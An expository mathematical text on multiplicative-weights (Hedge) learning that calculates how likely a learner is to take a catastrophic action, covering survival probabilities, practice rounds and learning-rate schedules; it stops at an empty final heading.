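# How likely a catastrophic action remains under multiplicative-weights learning

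## Multiplicative weights and how a bad action's probability falls

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights, is a rule for learning which action gives the highest reward in a repeated choice. The learner keeps a number, called a weight, for each action. Every round it picks an action at random, with probability proportional to weight, and then multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with that action's reward. These factors compound, so the weights of good actions pull ahead, much as a savings account at 4% pulls ahead of one at 2%. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) describe it as a simple idea discovered repeatedly in machine learning, optimisation and game theory.

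Under this rule, the probability of an action that consistently yields a lower reward than another falls exponentially fast but never reaches zero. The remaining probability is usually harmless, since a learner that shows the second-best advertisement once in a million rounds loses very little reward. It matters when an action is catastrophic, meaning that the learner must not take it even once. The remaining probability is then a chance of disaster, and one can calculate it from the update rule in a few lines of algebra.

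### The rule

There are K actions and T rounds; T is the horizon. In every round each action has a payoff between 0 and 1. The payoffs need not follow any pattern or probability law. Scarlett (2024), in *CS5275 Lecture 6*, allows even an adversary who sets them in response to what the learner has done so far. Each action i starts with a weight w_i, and in the usual case all the starting weights are equal. A round then has three steps:

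1. The learner picks action i with probability p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K).
2. It sees what every action paid.
3. It replaces each w_i with w_i × exp(η × payoff_i).

The learning rate η sets how strongly one round's payoffs change the weights. At η = 0.1, an action with a payoff of 1 gains about 10.5% in weight in a round, and an action with a payoff of 0 keeps its weight. At η = 1, the weight of an action with a payoff of 1 would grow by a factor of about 2.7.

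The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* (2025) states the rule in this payoff form. Much of the literature uses losses instead, and Scarlett converts between the two with loss = 1 − payoff. The loss version multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), which equals exp(η × payoff) times exp(−η). The factor exp(−η) is the same for every action, so it cancels when the learner divides by the total weight, and the two versions give identical probabilities.

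A closely related algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. Arora and colleagues take this linear form as their basic algorithm and regard Hedge as "not very different". The two forms nearly agree when η is small. With η = 0.1 and a loss of 1, the linear factor is 0.900 and the exponential factor is 0.905. At η = 0.5 the factors are further apart, at 0.500 and 0.607, and at η = 1 a loss of 1 would reduce the weight to zero under the linear form. Arora and colleagues keep η at or below 1/2, which rules out that case. The derivations below use the exponential form.

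### How fast a worse action fades

Suppose the catastrophic action pays Δ less than the best safe action in every round. Δ is the payoff gap, and it refers to the payoffs that the learner sees, whatever the true stakes are. Write w_c and w_s for the two weights and divide one update by the other:

new w_c / w_s = old w_c / w_s × exp(η × (payoff_c − payoff_s)) = old w_c / w_s × exp(−ηΔ)

The ratio of the two probabilities is the same as the ratio of the two weights, because both probabilities have the same total underneath. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a subtraction. The log-odds, the logarithm of the catastrophic action's probability divided by the safe action's, fall by exactly ηΔ every round:

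log-odds after t rounds = starting log-odds − ηΔt

With only two actions the safe one has whatever probability the catastrophic one lacks, so one can solve for the probability itself. If the catastrophic action starts with probability p0, then after t rounds of feedback it has

p_t = p0 / (p0 + (1 − p0) × exp(ηΔt))

and with equal starting weights, p0 = 1/2, this becomes 1 / (1 + exp(ηΔt)). Further actions can only take probability away from the catastrophic one, so with K equally weighted actions the same expression is an upper bound. None of this needs a theorem; it is arithmetic on the update rule. The same step does appear inside published proofs. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, bound a worse action's probability by an exponential in its accumulated disadvantage, and build their regret analysis on that.

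If the gap varies from round to round, the sum of the gaps so far replaces Δt, and the catastrophic action's log-odds rise in any round where it earns the higher reward.

Suppose η = 0.5, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.8, and a catastrophic action always gives 0.4. The gap Δ is 0.4, so ηΔ is 0.2. Each round multiplies the safe action's weight by exp(0.4) ≈ 1.492 and the catastrophic action's weight by exp(0.2) ≈ 1.221.

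| Rounds of feedback | Safe weight | Catastrophic weight | Probability of the catastrophic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.492 | 1.221 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 2.226 | 1.492 | 40.1% |
| 3 | 3.320 | 1.822 | 35.4% |
| 10 | 54.6 | 7.39 | 11.9% |
| 20 | 2,981 | 54.6 | 1.8% |
| 50 | about 485 million | 22,026 | 0.0045% |

The catastrophic action's weight rises throughout, but its probability falls because the other action's weight rises faster. Near 50%, the probability drops by roughly ηΔ/4 a round, which is five percentage points here. The fall becomes nearly exponential only once the probability is small, when each round multiplies it by a nearly constant factor, here about 0.82. In this example, the probability of taking the catastrophic action in a single round drops below one in a million after 70 rounds, and each further factor of ten takes about 11.5 more.

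Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, allow any starting weights and treat them as a "prior" over which actions will do well. If the catastrophic action starts at 1% instead of 50%, its log-odds start at −4.6 instead of 0. When the log-odds fall by 0.2 a round, the lower start saves the learner 23 rounds.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

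Each round multiplies an action's weight by the exponential of a finite number, which is always positive. An action that starts with positive weight therefore still has positive weight after every round, however poorly it performs. A probability of zero would require log-odds of minus infinity, which finitely many steps of size ηΔ cannot reach.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, studied a learner that combines the predictions of a pool of algorithms and multiplies the weight of each one that errs by a fixed number β. With β = 0, this is the older Halving Algorithm, in which one mistake removes a pool member for good. The Halving Algorithm works well as long as some member is always right, but if the data are noisy and every member eventually errs, the pool ends up empty. Setting β above zero is a deliberate way to avoid this, because then, as they write,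 "No single inconsistency can eliminate a function."

A learner that puts all its probability on the action with the lowest total loss so far can also do badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two actions, one with losses of 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other with losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. From the second round on, the leading action always incurs the next loss, so the learner loses nearly every round and ends up with about twice the loss of sticking to either action. Keeping some probability on the trailing action protects against such sequences. This makes sense if that action can lose at most one unit of payoff, but if the action is catastrophic, the remaining probability creates the danger.

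A weight of zero is just as permanent, because zero times any factor is zero. An action that starts with no weight therefore never gains any, even if it turns out to perform best. The plain rule can exclude an action completely only if its weight is set to zero before the first round. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a short proof of the same property for the rule's continuous-time version.

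Multiplicative weights and closely related rules never reduce an action's probability to exactly zero, but other rules that learn from accumulated payoffs can. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe a family of learners, each of which maximises its accumulated payoff minus a penalty on the probabilities it uses. Multiplicative weights uses an entropy penalty, whose slope becomes infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. With penalties that lack this steepness, the probability of a bad action can reach exactly zero.

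### Regret and feedback

The standard measure of success for such a learner is regret: the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total payoff, the latter averaged over the learner's random choices. With equal starting weights and payoffs in [0,1], multiplicative weights satisfies

regret ≤ ln K / η + ηT / 8

De Rooij and colleagues prove the bound by replacing the learner's expected loss in each round with a slightly smaller quantity, the "mix loss", which is −1/η times the logarithm of the average of exp(−η × loss) under the learner's current probabilities. The mix losses telescope when summed, and their total exceeds the best action's total loss by at most ln K / η, because the best action started with 1/K of the weight. The mix loss is at most η/8 below the expected loss in each round, which gives the second term.

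A larger η reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes √(T ln K / 2). For two actions and 1,000 rounds, this gives η ≈ 0.074 and a regret of at most 18.6, or under 0.02 per round. Whatever the payoffs, a learner tuned this way earns almost as much per round as the best single action, and the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The constants differ between texts, partly because some let payoffs range over [−1,1].

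So far we have assumed full feedback, meaning that after each round the learner sees the reward every action would have given. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the action it took. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) classifies online learning problems by their feedback, how strongly the environment resists the learner, and how much structure the problem has. The type of feedback matters greatly for a catastrophic action, because a learner with full feedback can find out that the action is bad without ever taking it, while a bandit learner has to take it to get direct evidence about it. Some bandit learners also impose an exploration floor, a minimum probability for every action, to make sure that they try each one.

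### Where the rule comes from

In their 2012 survey, Arora and colleagues trace the idea to "fictitious play", a procedure from the game theory of the early 1950s in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past moves. Multiplicative weights is a softer version that gives more probability to strategies that have done better, rather than giving all of it to the best one. In machine learning, the method began with Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, followed by Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority. Freund and Schapire then extended it from yes-or-no predictions to any bounded loss and named the result Hedge. They motivate it with a gambler who, after losing at the races, divides his stake among his friends according to how well each has been doing. What they call "net loss", later authors call regret. The 2012 survey collected the scattered versions into one algorithm with one analysis.

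Biology arrived at the same mathematics from another side. For small η, exp(η × payoff) is approximately 1 + η × payoff, and substituting this into the update shows that each probability changes by about η × p_i × (payoff_i − average payoff). Dividing by η and letting it shrink to zero gives the replicator equation, the standard model in evolutionary game theory of how types spread through a population:

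rate of change of p_i = p_i × (payoff_i − average payoff)

Under the replicator equation, types that do better than average grow as a share of the population and the rest shrink. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) treats this equation as the continuous-time counterpart of multiplicative weights, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the correspondence to apply results about dynamical systems to the training of several learning agents at once. For two actions with a constant gap Δ between them, the match is exact at any learning rate η. The worse action's probability p then changes at the rate −Δ × p × (1 − p). From an even start, the solution is p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ × time)), and the learner's probabilities lie on this curve at times 0, η, 2η and so on. The worse action's probability, like the share of a consistently worse type, keeps falling but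 never reaches zero.

After 50 rounds of the worked example, the chance that the learner picks the catastrophic action in the next round is about 1 in 22,000. But the learner has already made 50 random choices, the first at even odds. Since one catastrophic choice is enough, the total risk over those rounds is at least 50%, even though the probability shrinks each round.

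## Adding up the chance of a catastrophic choice over a run

In the worked example, where both actions start with equal weight and ηΔ is 0.2, the learner has a 98.9% chance of taking the catastrophic action at least once in its first 50 rounds. On average, it takes the action 3.7 times over those rounds. Both figures follow from the formula for p_t, and the same method works for any starting probability and learning speed.

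The setting here is the simplest one: full feedback, a fixed learning rate and a constant payoff gap. The rate and the gap matter only through their product, so write c = ηΔ for the amount by which the log-odds fall each round. Write r = p0 / (1 − p0) for the starting odds, so that equal weights give r = 1. In this notation

p_t = r × exp(−ct) / (1 + r × exp(−ct))

The learner uses p_0 in its first round, p_1 in its second, and so on. The totals below cover infinitely many rounds, so a finite run carries somewhat less risk. They are calculated from the update rule unless a source is cited.

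### A sum and a product

Two different totals describe the risk of a run:

expected number of catastrophic choices = p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + …

survival probability = (1 − p_0) × (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × …

The first uses the fact that the expected number of events that happen equals the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events influence one another. *Moment estimates in the first Borel-Cantelli Lemma* (Estrada and Högele, 2022) starts from the same fact. If the action is irreversible, the run stops at the first catastrophic choice, so the expected number refers to a hypothetical run that continues past that choice.

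The product requires the random draws to be independent. They are independent here as long as the payoffs do not depend on the learner's picks. With full feedback, the learner then sees the same payoffs whatever it picks, so the draws do not affect any p_t.

The union bound links the two totals. It states that the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the events' probabilities. In the other direction, 1 − p is never more than exp(−p), and multiplying these inequalities together over all rounds gives an upper limit on survival. So

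1 − expected number ≤ survival probability ≤ exp(−expected number)

When the expected number is small, these limits almost coincide. If the expected number is 10⁻⁴, the chance of catastrophe is also 10⁻⁴, to within 5 × 10⁻⁹. Once the expected number passes 1, the union bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1, and one has to calculate the product instead.

Whether the draws are independent across rounds greatly affects the survival probability but not the expected number of catastrophic actions. Suppose the learner draws a single random number between 0 and 1 before the run and takes the catastrophic action in every round where p_t exceeds it. The probability in each round is still p_t. But p_t only falls, so a learner that avoids the action in the first round avoids it forever, and the survival probability is 1 − p0, or 50% with equal weights. With fresh draws each round and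 c = 0.1, it is about 0.02%. Using a single draw makes the events nested, meaning each can happen only if the one before it did, and Estrada and Högele treat nested events as a separate case. Reusing one number also lets an opponent who watches the learner's choices work out roughly what the number is. The rest of this section assumes fresh draws.

### The expected number

The sum has no simple closed form, but it is close to the area under the curve p_t, which does. The derivative of −ln(1 + r × exp(−ct)) / c with respect to t is exactly p_t, so the area from t = 0 onwards is ln(1 + r) / c. Since 1 + r = 1 / (1 − p0), this equals

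−ln(1 − p0) / c

Because p_t falls steadily, the sum is larger than the area, by at most p0. The trapezium rule puts the difference at about p0/2, and the next correction, c × p0 × (1 − p0) / 12, is tiny unless c is large. For two equally weighted actions the result is

expected number ≈ ln 2 / c + 1/4

At c = 0.1 this gives 7.18. Adding up the individual terms gives the same figure.

With more than two actions, the expected number of catastrophic choices depends on how many actions are catastrophic. If one action out of K is catastrophic and the safe ones all earn the same reward, p0 is 1/K and the expected number is roughly 1 / (Kc). For 100 actions and c = 0.1, that is about 0.11. If some safe actions earn less than the best one, their weights shrink too, so they take less probability away from the catastrophic action. This raises the expected number, though never above the two-action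 figure of 7.2.

In the opposite case, only one action is safe and the other K − 1 are equally catastrophic. Then 1 − p0 is 1/K, and the expected number of catastrophic choices is about ln K / c, or 46.5 for 100 actions at c = 0.1. With one safe action, increasing the number of catastrophic actions from one to 99 multiplies the expected number by less than seven.

Mourtada and Gaïffas write out the exact sum for this second case, with a gap of 1, to prove a lower bound on regret. They note that the learner picks a bad action with probability at least 1/3 as long as the bad actions' combined weight is at least half the good action's, and they count the rounds for which this lasts. They also use the identity that expected regret equals the gap times the expected number of wrong choices when every wrong action has the same gap. This identity provides a check on the formula above, since multiplying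 ln K / (ηΔ) by Δ gives ln K / η, the first term of the standard regret bound.

### The survival probability

From the formula for p_t, 1 − p_t equals 1 / (1 + r × exp(−ct)). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln(survival) = ln(1 + r) + ln(1 + r × exp(−c)) + ln(1 + r × exp(−2c)) + …

The same comparison with an area works here. For equal weights, expand ln(1 + x) as x − x²/2 + x³/3 − … with x = exp(−ct). The k-th power of x has an area of 1 / (kc), so the total area is

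(1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + …) / c = π² / (12c)

The trapezium correction adds half of the first term, (ln 2) / 2, which becomes a factor of 1/√2. The result is

survival probability ≈ exp(−π² / (12c)) / √2

The next correction multiplies this by exp(−c/24), which lowers the answer from 0.311 to 0.298 at c = 1 and has little effect for smaller c.

For a general starting probability p0, the bracket becomes r − r²/4 + r³/9 − …, and √(1 − p0) replaces 1/√2. The series converges when the catastrophic action starts at 50% or less, and its sum is, up to signs, a function called the dilogarithm. The reciprocal of the survival probability is an infinite product known as a q-Pochhammer symbol. *c_eff for 3d N=2 theories* (2023) derives the symbol's expansion in dilogarithms for use in quantum field theory. Substituting −r and exp(−c) into that expansion gives the same leading terms as the area argument.

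The table gives both totals for two equally weighted actions.

| c | For example | Expected number of catastrophic choices | Survival probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η = 1, Δ = 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | η = 0.1, Δ = 1 | 7.2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01 | η = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 | 70 | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁶ |

Making c ten times smaller makes the expected number of catastrophic actions about ten times larger, and the survival probability falls to roughly its tenth power. Even the fast learner in the first row, whose log-odds fall by one unit each round, takes the catastrophic action at least once in 70% of runs. A larger η would help in this setting, but it has drawbacks that depend on the horizon and on how reliable the payoffs are.

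Exp(−expected number of catastrophic choices) overestimates the probability of survival. At c = 0.1, it gives exp(−7.18), or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is four times the true probability. At c = 0.01, it is too high by a factor of several hundred thousand. The error arises because the approximation 1 − p ≈ exp(−p) is good for small p but poor near 50%, where a slow learner spends many rounds.

### Where in the run the risk falls

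Since the probability never reaches zero, every round adds something to the total. One might expect endless small additions to make catastrophe certain in the end. They do not, because they shrink geometrically. Once p_t is small, each term is about exp(−c) times the one before, and the sum of everything from round t onwards is close to

p_t / (1 − exp(−c)), or roughly p_t / c for small c

Late in a run, therefore, the total risk over all remaining rounds is only about 1/c times the risk in the next round. After 50 rounds of feedback, the learner in the worked example had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of picking the catastrophic action in the next round. The chance that it ever picks the action after that point is about 1 in 4,000, however long it continues.

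Nearly all of the risk comes early. With equal weights and c = 0.1, the first ten rounds account for 54% of the expected catastrophic choices, the first 27 for 90% and the first 50 for 99%. The chance of getting through the first ten rounds without a catastrophic choice is 0.65%. A learner that gets through 50 rounds without one has a 93% chance of never taking the catastrophic action.

The expected number therefore converges to a limit instead of growing with the length of the run. Mourtada and Gaïffas similarly note that, in an experiment with ten actions and random losses, the expected regret of Hedge with a fixed learning rate converges to a limit that depends on that rate.

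### A small starting probability

Equal weights are the worst of the natural starting points, because the learner begins with a one-half chance of choosing the catastrophic action. If p0 is small, −ln(1 − p0) is almost exactly p0, so the expected number of catastrophic choices is about p0 / c, or 1/c times the first round's risk. The table shows the results for a slow learner with c = 0.01.

| Starting probability p0 | Expected number of catastrophic choices | Chance of at least one |
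|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | all but certain |
| 10% | 10.6 | 99.998% |
| 1% | 1.01 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |

At this speed, a starting probability of 1% leaves a 64% chance of catastrophe, because the probability stays near 1% for dozens of rounds. Starting at one in a million keeps the total risk over an endless run near one in ten thousand. To keep the total risk below some tolerance ε, p0 must be below about cε, so a slower learner must start with a lower probability.

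The starting weights, which Freund and Schapire treat as a prior, matter most here. If someone already knows that an action is dangerous, they can give it a tiny weight, and the learner then skips the rounds in which most of the risk would otherwise fall. The drawback arises only if the prior is wrong and the action turns out to be the best one, in which case the learner takes correspondingly longer to adopt it.

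### Rounds of harmless practice

The learner can also avoid the early risk by practising where its choices have no consequences. Under full feedback, it can update its weights for n rounds before it starts choosing actions.

After n rounds of practice, the union bound limits the remaining risk to p_n + p_{n+1} + … Each term is at most r × exp(−ct), and these form a geometric series, so

remaining risk ≤ r × exp(−cn) / (1 − exp(−c))

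Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for n gives

n = [ln r + ln(1/ε) + ln(1 / (1 − exp(−c)))] / c

With equal weights, c = 0.1 and a tolerance of one in a million, the three terms in the bracket are 0, 13.82 and 2.35. Their sum divided by 0.1 is 161.7, so 162 rounds are enough. At c = 1, 15 rounds are enough, and at c = 0.01, 1,843 are.

The third term is needed because the tolerance applies to all future rounds combined. With c = 0.1, the probability in a single round drops below one in a million after 139 rounds of feedback, and another 23 rounds of practice bring the total over all later rounds below that level. Making the tolerance ten times stricter takes ln 10 / c more rounds, which is also 23 here. Since the number of rounds depends on ε only through its logarithm, even extreme tolerances can be met in a reasonable number of rounds when c is not too small.

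Practice and a low starting probability are interchangeable because both lower the log-odds of the catastrophic action when the real run begins. At c = 0.01, a learner that starts with a one-in-a-million chance of choosing that action needs 462 practice rounds to reach the same tolerance, while one that starts from equal weights needs 1,843.

*On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) proves a related result for a continuous-time learner that sees payoffs with random noise. It bounds the average time until the probability of a dominated action first falls to a given level δ. For exponential weights with a fixed learning rate and noise of constant variance, the bound has the form (constant + ln(1/δ)) / (η × smallest payoff gap), where the constant depends on the starting weights. This matches the first two terms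 of the practice formula. The bound has no counterpart to the third term because it covers only the time until the probability first reaches δ, not the risk that accumulates afterwards.

The practice formula depends on two conditions. First, the catastrophic action must have the same payoff gap in practice as in the real run. If it has a high payoff in practice, practice increases the risk. Second, the learner must keep updating once the real run starts, because a policy that stops learning keeps the same small risk in every later round, and the sum of those risks grows without limit.

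### The general test

The geometric decay in this section depends on a constant gap and a fixed rate. For other patterns of falling probabilities, two classical results from the early twentieth century, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, settle what happens in an endless run:

- If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.
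- If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

Under the conditions of this section, the sum of the probabilities is finite, so the learner makes only finitely many catastrophic choices. If the probability fell only as 1/t, the sum would be infinite, and a learner that draws its action independently each round would choose the catastrophic action infinitely often, even though the probability tends to zero. It would also do so if the probability stayed above a fixed positive level, as it does under an exploration floor.

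The second lemma requires independence. Suppose a learner draws one random number, reuses it in every round, and takes the catastrophic action in round t whenever 1/t exceeds that number. Its expected number of catastrophic choices is infinite, yet in every run it stops making them after finitely many rounds. For learners whose probabilities depend on their own earlier choices, a conditional version of the lemmas replaces each probability with the probability given everything that has happened so far.

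The Borel-Cantelli lemmas usually come without numerical bounds, but Arthan and Oliva (2020) derive versions that have them in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem*. For the first lemma, the chance that any of the events happens after round n is at most the sum of their probabilities over the remaining rounds. The practice formula uses this bound. For the second, if the probabilities from some round onwards add up to N, the chance that at least one of those events happens is at least 1 − exp(−N), which is 63% for N = 1 and 99.9% for N = 7.

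Whether the sum is finite is a poor guide to the danger in a particular run. At c = 0.01 with equal weights, the sum is finite, but the learner makes 70 catastrophic choices on average. If the action is irreversible, the first one does the harm, even if only finitely many more would have followed. Conversely, the danger can be nearly zero over any realistic horizon when the sum is infinite. If the probability in round t is 1 / (1000t) and the draws are independent, catastrophe is certain in an endless run. Yet the expected number of catastrophic choices over a billion rounds is only about 0.02, and it does not reach 1 until roughly round 10⁴³⁴.

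## How the learning rate and the horizon set the total risk

In c = ηΔ, the environment fixes the payoff gap Δ, and the designer chooses the learning rate η. Designers usually choose the rate that minimises the worst-case regret bound, η = √(8 ln K / T). This rate falls as the planned horizon T grows, so a learner designed for a longer run learns more slowly.

Unless stated otherwise, the setting is still two actions with equal starting weights, and figures without a named source are calculated from the update rule.

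### The regret-optimal rate

In the version of the algorithm that *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) describes, the horizon is an input from which the algorithm computes its rate. For two actions the rate is √(8 ln 2 / T), or about 2.35/√T. Putting this into ln 2 / (ηΔ), the main term of the expected number, gives

expected number ≈ √(ln 2 / 8) × √T / Δ ≈ 0.29 √T / Δ

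With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the learning rate is 0.0235, c is 0.00235, and the learner makes about 294 catastrophic choices on average. Its survival probability is around 10⁻¹⁵². The formula assumes an endless run, but by round 10,000 the log-odds of the catastrophic action have fallen by 23.5, so later rounds would add almost nothing. The formula slightly overestimates the total for short runs, which end before the learner has finished learning. At T = 100 it gives 29 catastrophic choices, while the true average is 26.

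Over a horizon 100 times longer, the learner makes ten times as many catastrophic choices, or about 2,940 in a million rounds. Their share of all rounds falls from 2.9% to 0.29%, so the learner's average payoff improves even as the count rises. The learner loses Δ times the number of these choices in total payoff, or 0.29√T. That is exactly half the worst-case regret bound of √(T ln 2 / 2), so a learner that makes thousands of catastrophic choices is still well within its guarantee.

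Mourtada and Gaïffas's lower bound for a constant gap of 1 shows that regret grows like √T for any fixed learning rate of the form c₀√(ln K / T). The bound is √(T ln K) / (3c₀) for all but very short runs. For two actions and c₀ = √8, it comes to 0.098√T, a third of the value from the direct sum.

With 100 actions, T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the learner is expected to take a catastrophic action about 1.7 times if one action is catastrophic and the other 99 are safe and equally good. If 99 actions are catastrophic and one is safe, the expected number is about 760.

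Assigning the catastrophic action an enormous loss cannot speed up the learning beyond a fixed limit if the learning rate is chosen to minimise the regret bound. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates the bound for losses between 0 and L, where the second term grows from ηT / 8 to ηTL² / 8. The rate that minimises this bound is L times smaller than for losses between 0 and 1. The catastrophic action has a gap of at most L, so c is at most √(8 ln K / T), however large L is. Even at that limit, the learner makes about 29 catastrophic choices with two actions and T = 10,000. The smaller rate also makes the learner L times slower at telling the safe actions apart, because the gaps between them do not grow with L.

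Raising the learning rate itself works better. Doubling it from the regret-optimal value halves one term of the regret bound and doubles the other, so the bound rises by 25%, but the number of catastrophic choices halves.

### Two ways to let the rate shrink

If the horizon is unknown, the designer can let the rate fall as the run goes on. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, compare two versions of multiplicative weights that do this. One applies the current rate to total past payoffs, so each action's probability is proportional to exp(η_t × total payoff so far). The other multiplies each round's payoff by that round's own rate and never revises the result. Up to a shift of one round, the log-odds of the catastrophic action after t rounds are

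- current rate on totals: −Δ × η_t × t
- each round's own rate: −Δ × (η_1 + η_2 + … + η_t)

The two versions are the same when the learning rate is constant, but if the rate falls over time, the second lowers the log-odds further because every earlier rate was higher than the current one.

Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020) explain in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* that pulling the learner slightly back towards its starting point after each update turns the own-rate version into the totals version. For two actions that start with equal weight, this pull multiplies the log-odds by η_{t+1} / η_t, a number just below 1.

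This pull keeps old evidence from becoming too hard to overturn. Suppose the rates are proportional to 1/√t, and action A yields 1 and action B yields 0 for the first quarter of a long run of T rounds, after which the payoffs swap. The own-rate learner's log-odds depend on sums of 1/√t, which grow like 2√t. The first quarter contributes as much to that sum as the other three quarters together, so the learner stays with A almost to the end. Its total payoff is about T/4, while B's is 3T/4, so its regret is about T/2. The totals learner switches at the halfway point, when the total payoffs are equal, and has very little regret. Fang and colleagues cite a theorem of Orabona and Pál that the own-rate version can have regret proportional to T with such rates.

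Misleading feedback early in a run has a similar effect. Suppose the catastrophic action's reward appears to be 1 higher than the safe action's in each of the first ten rounds, then is 0.1 lower in every later round. With rates proportional to 1/√t, the totals learner returns to even odds by round 110, but the own-rate learner takes until about round 800. Amir and colleagues prove the general result for random losses when an adversary can alter the feedback by a total of C. The totals version has regret of order ln K / Δ + C, while the own-rate version has regret of at least order C / Δ once C is large enough, unless its rates were set using knowledge of C and Δ. In their simulations, the own-rate version did better on honest feedback and much worse on corrupted feedback.

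### Fast and slow schedules

Take rates of the form η_t = a × t^(−β), with β between 0 and 1. In the totals version, the log-odds fall as aΔ × t^(1−β). In the own-rate version, the sum of the rates is close to a × t^(1−β) / (1 − β), so the log-odds fall in the same way but by a larger multiple. In both versions the probability eventually behaves like

p_t ≈ exp(−constant × t^(1−β))

This is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power of t. At β = 1/2, doubling the log-odds takes four times as many rounds, compared with twice as many at a constant rate. The sum over all rounds is still finite for every β below 1, so the learner makes only finitely many catastrophic choices.

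At β = 1 the picture changes. Let η_t = λ/t. In the totals version, η_t × t is always λ, so the log-odds stay at −λΔ and the learner stops improving. In the own-rate version, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like ln t, which gives a power law:

p_t ≈ constant × t^(−λΔ)

The sum of these probabilities is finite only if λΔ is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the catastrophic action still has a probability of 27% after 10,000 rounds, and a learner that draws a new action independently each round will keep returning to it forever. Making the sum finite would require λ above 10. The learning rate in the first round would then also be above 10, so if the catastrophic action's payoff were 1 higher in that round, its odds would be multiplied by over 22,000. The designer also has to know a lower bound on Δ to choose a large enough λ.

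### A total that does not grow with the horizon

The standard decreasing schedule is η_t = 2√(ln K / t), applied to total payoffs. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that a learner using this schedule has regret of at most √(T ln K) at every T. This is √2 times the bound for a learner that knows the horizon in advance. A more elaborate strategy in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) removes most of this gap when there are many actions.

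For two actions, the schedule gives p_t ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(b√t)), where b = 2√(ln 2) × Δ, or about 1.67Δ. To find the area under this curve, substitute u = b√t, which turns dt into 2u du / b². The area is then 2/b² times the integral of u / (1 + exp(u)). That integral equals 1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − …, or π²/12, the same series that appeared in the survival probability. So

expected number ≈ π² / (6b²) = π² / (24 ln 2 × Δ²) ≈ 0.59 / Δ²

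The horizon has dropped out. The table compares the schedules at Δ = 0.1, with the rounding corrections included.

| Rounds played | Fixed rate tuned to that horizon | 2√(ln 2 / t) on totals | 2√(ln 2 / t), each round's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 295 | 60 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,944 | 60 | 18 |

Nearly all of the risk comes early, and the decreasing rate is higher than the fixed one for the first half of the run. However, the fixed-rate learner is safer by the end. At round 10,000, its probability of a catastrophic choice is 6 × 10⁻¹¹, about a thousandth of the decreasing-rate learner's 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the learner can practise harmlessly first, it needs about 8,400 rounds of practice at the fixed rate to bring all later risk below one in a million, and about 16,200 at the decreasing rate. A decreasing rate is therefore better for a learner that starts acting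 at once, while a fixed rate can be better after long practice.

These figures assume a gap that is the same every round. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the result also holds for random payoffs. They assume at least three actions, losses drawn independently each round from a fixed distribution, and a best action whose mean loss is at least Δ lower than any other's. With the same schedule, the expected shortfall against that action is at most (4 ln K + 25) / Δ for any horizon T. Each wrong choice adds at least Δ to the expected shortfall, so the expected number of wrong choices is at most (4 ln K + 25) / Δ². For three actions and Δ = 0.1, this bound is about 2,900, which is loose.

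The proof splits the run at about round 8 ln K / Δ². Before that round, noise can hide the best action, but the worst-case bound for a run of that length limits the damage. Afterward, the best action almost certainly leads by a margin that grows in proportion to t, and the other actions' weights shrink like exp(−constant × Δ√t). The argument works without the learner knowing the gap Δ because, for every value of Δ, a learning rate of order √(ln K / t) makes the other actions' weights negligible at about the time the evidence becomes reliable.

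In the paper's ten-action experiment, with a gap of 0.1, the decreasing schedule had a small regret that levelled off, while a fixed rate tuned to the horizon did considerably worse. The paper recommends the decreasing schedule even when the designer knows the horizon.

When payoffs are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee a number of wrong choices that scales much better than 1/Δ². For any learner with K ≥ 4 actions and a long enough run, Mourtada and Gaïffas construct a case where regret is at least ln K / (256Δ). Every wrong action in that case has the same gap Δ, so the learner makes at least ln K / (256Δ²) wrong choices.

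If payoffs have little noise, however, the decreasing schedule is needlessly slow. With a steady gap of 0.01, it leads to about 5,900 catastrophic choices, compared with about 70 at a fixed rate of 1. Algorithms such as de Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge set the rate from the payoffs observed so far and can keep it high when those payoffs are consistent.

### Restarts and the doubling trick

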